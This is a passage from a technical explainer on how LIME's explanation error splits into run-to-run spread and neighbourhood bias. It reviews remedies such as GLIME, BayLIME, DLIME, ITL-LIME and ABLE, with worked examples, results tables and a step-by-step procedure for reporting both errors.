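Both figures are sample sizes that suffice, so they do not prove the conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples. For LIME without a penalty, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a bound that grows as $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of patches and $\nu$ is the kernel width. This bound is not exponential in $d$, but doubling $d$ still multiplies the main term by 128, so finer segmentation can require many more samples.

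Tan and colleagues explained 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each and compared the top 20 patches. At a width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. This result is hard to interpret for GLIME's binomial version. At that width, the formula hides each patch about once in 9 million draws. If the experiment followed it, 400 samples would almost certainly all be the unaltered photograph. A regression cannot learn anything about the patches from identical samples, but repeated runs would still agree perfectly if the software broke ties in a fixed order.

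A user who wants such a narrow neighbourhood does not need random sampling. At this width, if LIME is fitted with an intercept and no penalty, its weight for a patch converges to almost exactly the drop in the classifier's output when only that patch is hidden. For an image with 20 patches, 21 queries therefore give all the weights, one with nothing hidden and one for each hidden patch.

GLIME's Gaussian version also changes the neighbourhood. It adds normal noise to the input and weights every sample equally, so it needs no replacement colour for hidden patches. When applied to the raw features without a penalty, it is the same fit as C-LIME, which gave (2.19, 3.71) on the worked network with noise of 0.5 and approaches (2, 4) as the noise shrinks. It can therefore reduce the bias from a wide neighbourhood. In Tan and colleagues' tests it still fits the probability, so saturation remains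 a problem. A penalty would also shrink the fitted weights when the noise is small.

The main experiments measured prediction fidelity and agreement between runs, but not distance from exact weights. In a further test, ten participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding of the image. GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96, but an explanation that matches what people expect can still be wrong about the network.

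### Adding prior knowledge

Ridge regression is equivalent to a Bayesian estimate with a prior belief that every weight is near zero. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, let the user supply a different prior, such as the average explanation of similar inputs. For one standardised feature and equally weighted samples, the estimate is

$$w = k\,\mu_0 + (1-k)\,w_{\text{LS}}, \qquad k = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha \pi n}$$

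where $\mu_0$ is the prior weight, $w_{\text{LS}}$ the least-squares weight, $\lambda$ the strength of the prior, $\pi$ the weight of each sample and $\alpha$ the precision, the inverse of the noise variance. The prior acts like $\lambda$ earlier observations. As $n$ grows, the new samples take over.

If we hold $k$ fixed, the prior multiplies the spread between runs by $(1-k)^2$, because it is the same in every run. It does this whether or not it is correct. Suppose a surrogate of the worked network averages (2.5, 3.5) at (1, 0.5), where the exact weights are (2, 4), and the user gives the prior half the influence:

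| Prior | Average explanation | Squared bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.50 | unchanged |
| (2, 4), the exact weights | (2.25, 3.75) | 0.125 | one-quarter |
| (3, 3), from inputs across the border | (2.75, 3.25) | 1.125 | one-quarter |

The last two would score equally well on a measure of run-to-run consistency. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that a user should not discard evidence without a reason.

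One experiment ran LIME and BayLIME 200 times on house-price records and measured the consistency of their explanations with Kendall's $W$. Agreement between LIME's runs was very low when each run used few samples, especially fewer than about 200. BayLIME was much more consistent than LIME with an informative prior, but no better without one. The prior came from LIME explanations of similar records, so any bias common to those explanations would carry over to BayLIME.

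For images, they took the prior from Grad-CAM and measured fidelity by removing or restoring the most important parts of the picture. BayLIME did better than LIME and SHAP on average over 1,000 images, with the largest advantage when samples were scarce. They also explained traffic-sign classifiers with planted triggers, small patterns that make a network predict the wrong sign. A trigger detector supplied the prior. Fidelity here is the area shared by the highlighted patches and the true trigger, divided by their combined area:

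| Method | BadNet attack | TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger detector alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

Because the trigger is a known cause of the prediction, this is better evidence than agreement between runs. However, the gains over LIME are small, and the score measures only the location of the important pixels. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the weights with exact weights in these tests.

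*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) uses Bayesian regression to report uncertainty instead of adding outside knowledge. Its method, BayesLIME, gives each weight a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability under the regression model. Users can also use the intervals to estimate how many samples they need for a chosen level of certainty. BayesLIME can then concentrate its sampling where uncertainty is greatest.

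These intervals describe uncertainty about the surrogate's weights. In the worked example with noise of 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the fitted weights average 2.19 and 3.71 and vary by 0.025 between runs. Correct 95 per cent intervals for this sampling noise would be about 2.14 to 2.24 and 3.66 to 3.76, and neither contains the exact weight. More samples would narrow the intervals around the same wrong values.

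### Using a fixed set of real records

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, uses no random samples. According to *ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, finds the cluster closest to the input, and fits the surrogate to the records in that cluster. With the same training data and settings, every run uses the same records and returns the same weights.

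That says nothing about whether the weights are right. Suppose the cluster for the input (1, 0.5) in the worked network contains four records:

| Record | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 2.2 |
| (1.4, 0.5) | 3.8 |
| (0.6, 1.5) | 5.3 |
| (1.4, 1.5) | 7.7 |

Least squares gives (2.5, 3.5) every time, with an $R^2$ of 0.990. Two of the records lie across the border, so the squared bias is 0.5 even though the spread is zero. Only changing the records can reduce this error, and a small dataset may have none closer. Zhou and colleagues raise the same concern about DLIME, and add that the user needs access to the training data.

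ITL-LIME is designed to fill the gaps with records from a larger, related dataset. It divides that dataset into clusters, each represented by a real record. It takes the cluster whose representative is closest to the input and has the same label, and combines its members with the input's neighbours in the smaller dataset. A neural network called an encoder converts the records into vectors, and the linear fit gives more weight to records whose vectors are closer to the input's.

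Raza and colleagues tested this on diabetes records from the Virgin Islands. They had 763 of these and borrowed from 96,738 records for the mainland United States. They explained the predictions of a neural network with four hidden layers on 40 records, running each method five times and comparing the top three features. The results include several of the other remedies:

| Method | Jaccard overlap | F1 score | Area under the ROC curve |
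|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.790 | 0.573 | 0.809 |
| Stabilized-LIME | 0.971 | 0.641 | 0.859 |
| BayLIME | 1.000 | 0.596 | 0.806 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.864 |
| ITL-LIME | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.904 |

The last two columns show how well the surrogate reproduces the network's classifications. Three methods each agree perfectly between runs but differ in fidelity, and BayLIME's area under the curve is slightly below that of ordinary LIME. ITL-LIME has the best fidelity in this test. Both scores concern predictions, and Raza and colleagues did not measure how far the surrogate's weights were from the network's own.

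ITL-LIME's perfect agreement also depends on how it is measured. Training the encoder involves randomly replacing feature values, so the sample weights can vary between training runs even when the records stay the same. The top three features could stay the same while their weights in the explanation changed.

### Changing the objective or the surrogate

LINEX (Locally Invariant Explanations, 2023) changes the fitting objective by dividing the perturbed samples into several sets and looking for weights that work in all of them. It therefore tends to give no weight to a feature whose effect changes sign nearby. At (1, −2) in the worked network, the weight of $x_1$ is −1, but it becomes 2 across the nearest border. If the neighbourhood covers both sides, LINEX could drop $x_1$. The explanation would be more stable, but it would not show that raising $x_1$ slightly makes the first class less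 likely.

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, fit the surrogate around the decision boundary instead of around the input:

1. Add bounded noise to the input to create 150 nearby points.
2. From each point, run an adversarial attack that finds a small change sufficient to alter the predicted class.
3. Run another attack from the altered point to return to the original class. The two attacked points now lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides.
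4. Fit a logistic regression to the class labels of all the pairs.

ABLE largely avoids the flat probabilities around a confident prediction because it samples where the predicted class changes. However, it estimates the weights at the nearby boundary, which can differ from the exact weights at the input. At (1, 0.5), the nearest boundary is in the same region as the input, so ABLE should recover the direction of (2, 4) if its attacks find that part of the boundary. At (1, −2), the weights at the nearest boundary are again (2, 4), but the exact weights at the input are (−1, 1). Even if ABLE made no error, its explanation would have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the exact weights.

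Khadka and colleagues tested three types of neural network on six tabular datasets, with 100 inputs per dataset and ten random seeds. The version of ABLE with the best fidelity had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. However, they evaluated each method in its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's had a radius of only 0.2, so we cannot conclude from these results that ABLE would fit the classifier better than LIME on the same points.

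GLIME's average $R^2$ in this test was also 0.502, as we would expect from a method with the same limit as LIME but less sampling noise. The stability scores were 0.932 for the best version of ABLE, 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME. Khadka and colleagues calculated these scores by comparing the top features of an input with those of a slightly noisy copy, so the scores reflect both consistency between neighbouring inputs and consistency between runs.

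One of the three network types tested was a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Its exact local weights were available, but the tests did not use them. Three of ABLE's four attacks require the network's gradients. A user who has access to those can get the exact local weights from one backward pass, and needs ABLE only to study the boundary. The fourth attack uses only queries and had an average $R^2$ of 0.831.

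A more flexible surrogate can fit a wide neighbourhood better without making it any smaller. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* first fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples, then converts it into a small neural network that makes the same splits. It replaces each abrupt split of feature $x_j$ at a threshold $a$ with the smooth function

$$\tanh\bigl(\gamma(x_j - a)\bigr)$$

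where $\gamma$ controls how sharp the split is, and adjusts the whole network by gradient descent to match the classifier.

The test covered eight datasets and explained a network with hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. The neural tree had a higher $R^2$ than a linear surrogate on seven of them. Agreement between runs is the average cosine similarity:

| Dataset | R², linear | R², neural tree | Agreement, linear | Agreement, neural tree |
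|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The paper suggests that more variation between runs can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This helps only if the user can recognise that explanation, and the variation gives no way to do so. A researcher could compare the smooth surrogate's gradient at the input with that of the original network. The main results measure agreement between runs, prediction fidelity and neighbour consistency, but not distance from exact weights, so we do not know whether the better fit produces better local weights.

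### Which part of the error each remedy can reduce

| Remedy | Spread between runs | Bias from the neighbourhood | Ridge shrinkage | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More samples, as in Stabilized-LIME | reduces | no effect | reduces, very slowly in a small neighbourhood | no effect |
| GLIME, binomial version | reduces | no effect | reduces | no effect |
| GLIME, Gaussian version | reduces | reduces if the noise is small | worse if the noise is small | no effect |
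| BayLIME | reduces | depends on the prior | pulls towards the prior instead of zero | depends on the prior |
| BayesLIME | measures, and reduces with more samples | no effect | no direct correction | no effect |
| DLIME | removes | depends on the records | depends on the regression | no effect |
| ABLE | can reduce | replaces it with a boundary explanation | does not use ridge | largely avoids |
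| Neural decision tree | can increase | can improve predictions, effect on weights unknown | does not use ridge | no effect |

None of these methods corrects the error from quartile bins unless the user also turns binning off. Fitting the log-odds deals with the softmax's saturation more directly than any of these methods and can be combined with most of them.

### An order of action

For someone who has to explain a prediction now, the choice of method matters less than the order in which they make the choices.

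1. **State the question and choose its reference.** If the network is accessible and the question concerns small changes, compute the gradient of the log-odds between two named classes and stop there. If the question concerns a specific larger change, run the network on the changed input.
2. **If only a service is available, check what it returns.** With full-precision probabilities, continuous inputs and not too many features, OpenAPI may recover the exact weights. If the service rounds its probabilities heavily, collect samples where the smaller probability still has several significant digits.
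3. **Fit the surrogate to the log-odds.** Turn binning off, keep all the features, centre the samples on the input and weight them equally. Set the penalty to zero and use many more samples than features.
4. **Change the scale of the sampling.** Draw new samples at several scales. If the weights stay the same over a range of scales, use that range. If they keep changing, report the scale with the explanation, because the weights describe an average over that neighbourhood.
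5. **Repeat the run with at least ten different seeds.** If the spread is too large, increase the sample size.
6. **Test the same settings where the answer is known.** Train a ReLU network on the same task, explain many of its predictions with the surrogate, and compare the results with its exact weights. Report the bias and the spread separately.

The last step also applies when the model behind a service is unknown, but the stand-in then gives only a rough estimate of the error. If the service's weights change faster with distance than the stand-in's, the service will have a larger neighbourhood bias. The user can check for this by comparing how much the surrogate's weights shift between scales on the two models. If they shift much more on the service, the error measured on the stand-in is probably too low an estimate for the service.

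The report should give both errors as percentages of the length of the exact weight vector, so that readers can judge their size. In the worked network with noise of 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the average explanation is (2.19, 3.71) and the exact one is (2, 4). The average differs from the exact explanation by about 8 per cent, while a single run typically differs from the average by about 0.8 per cent. A user who saw only the 0.8 per cent figure would think the explanation about ten times more accurate than it is.
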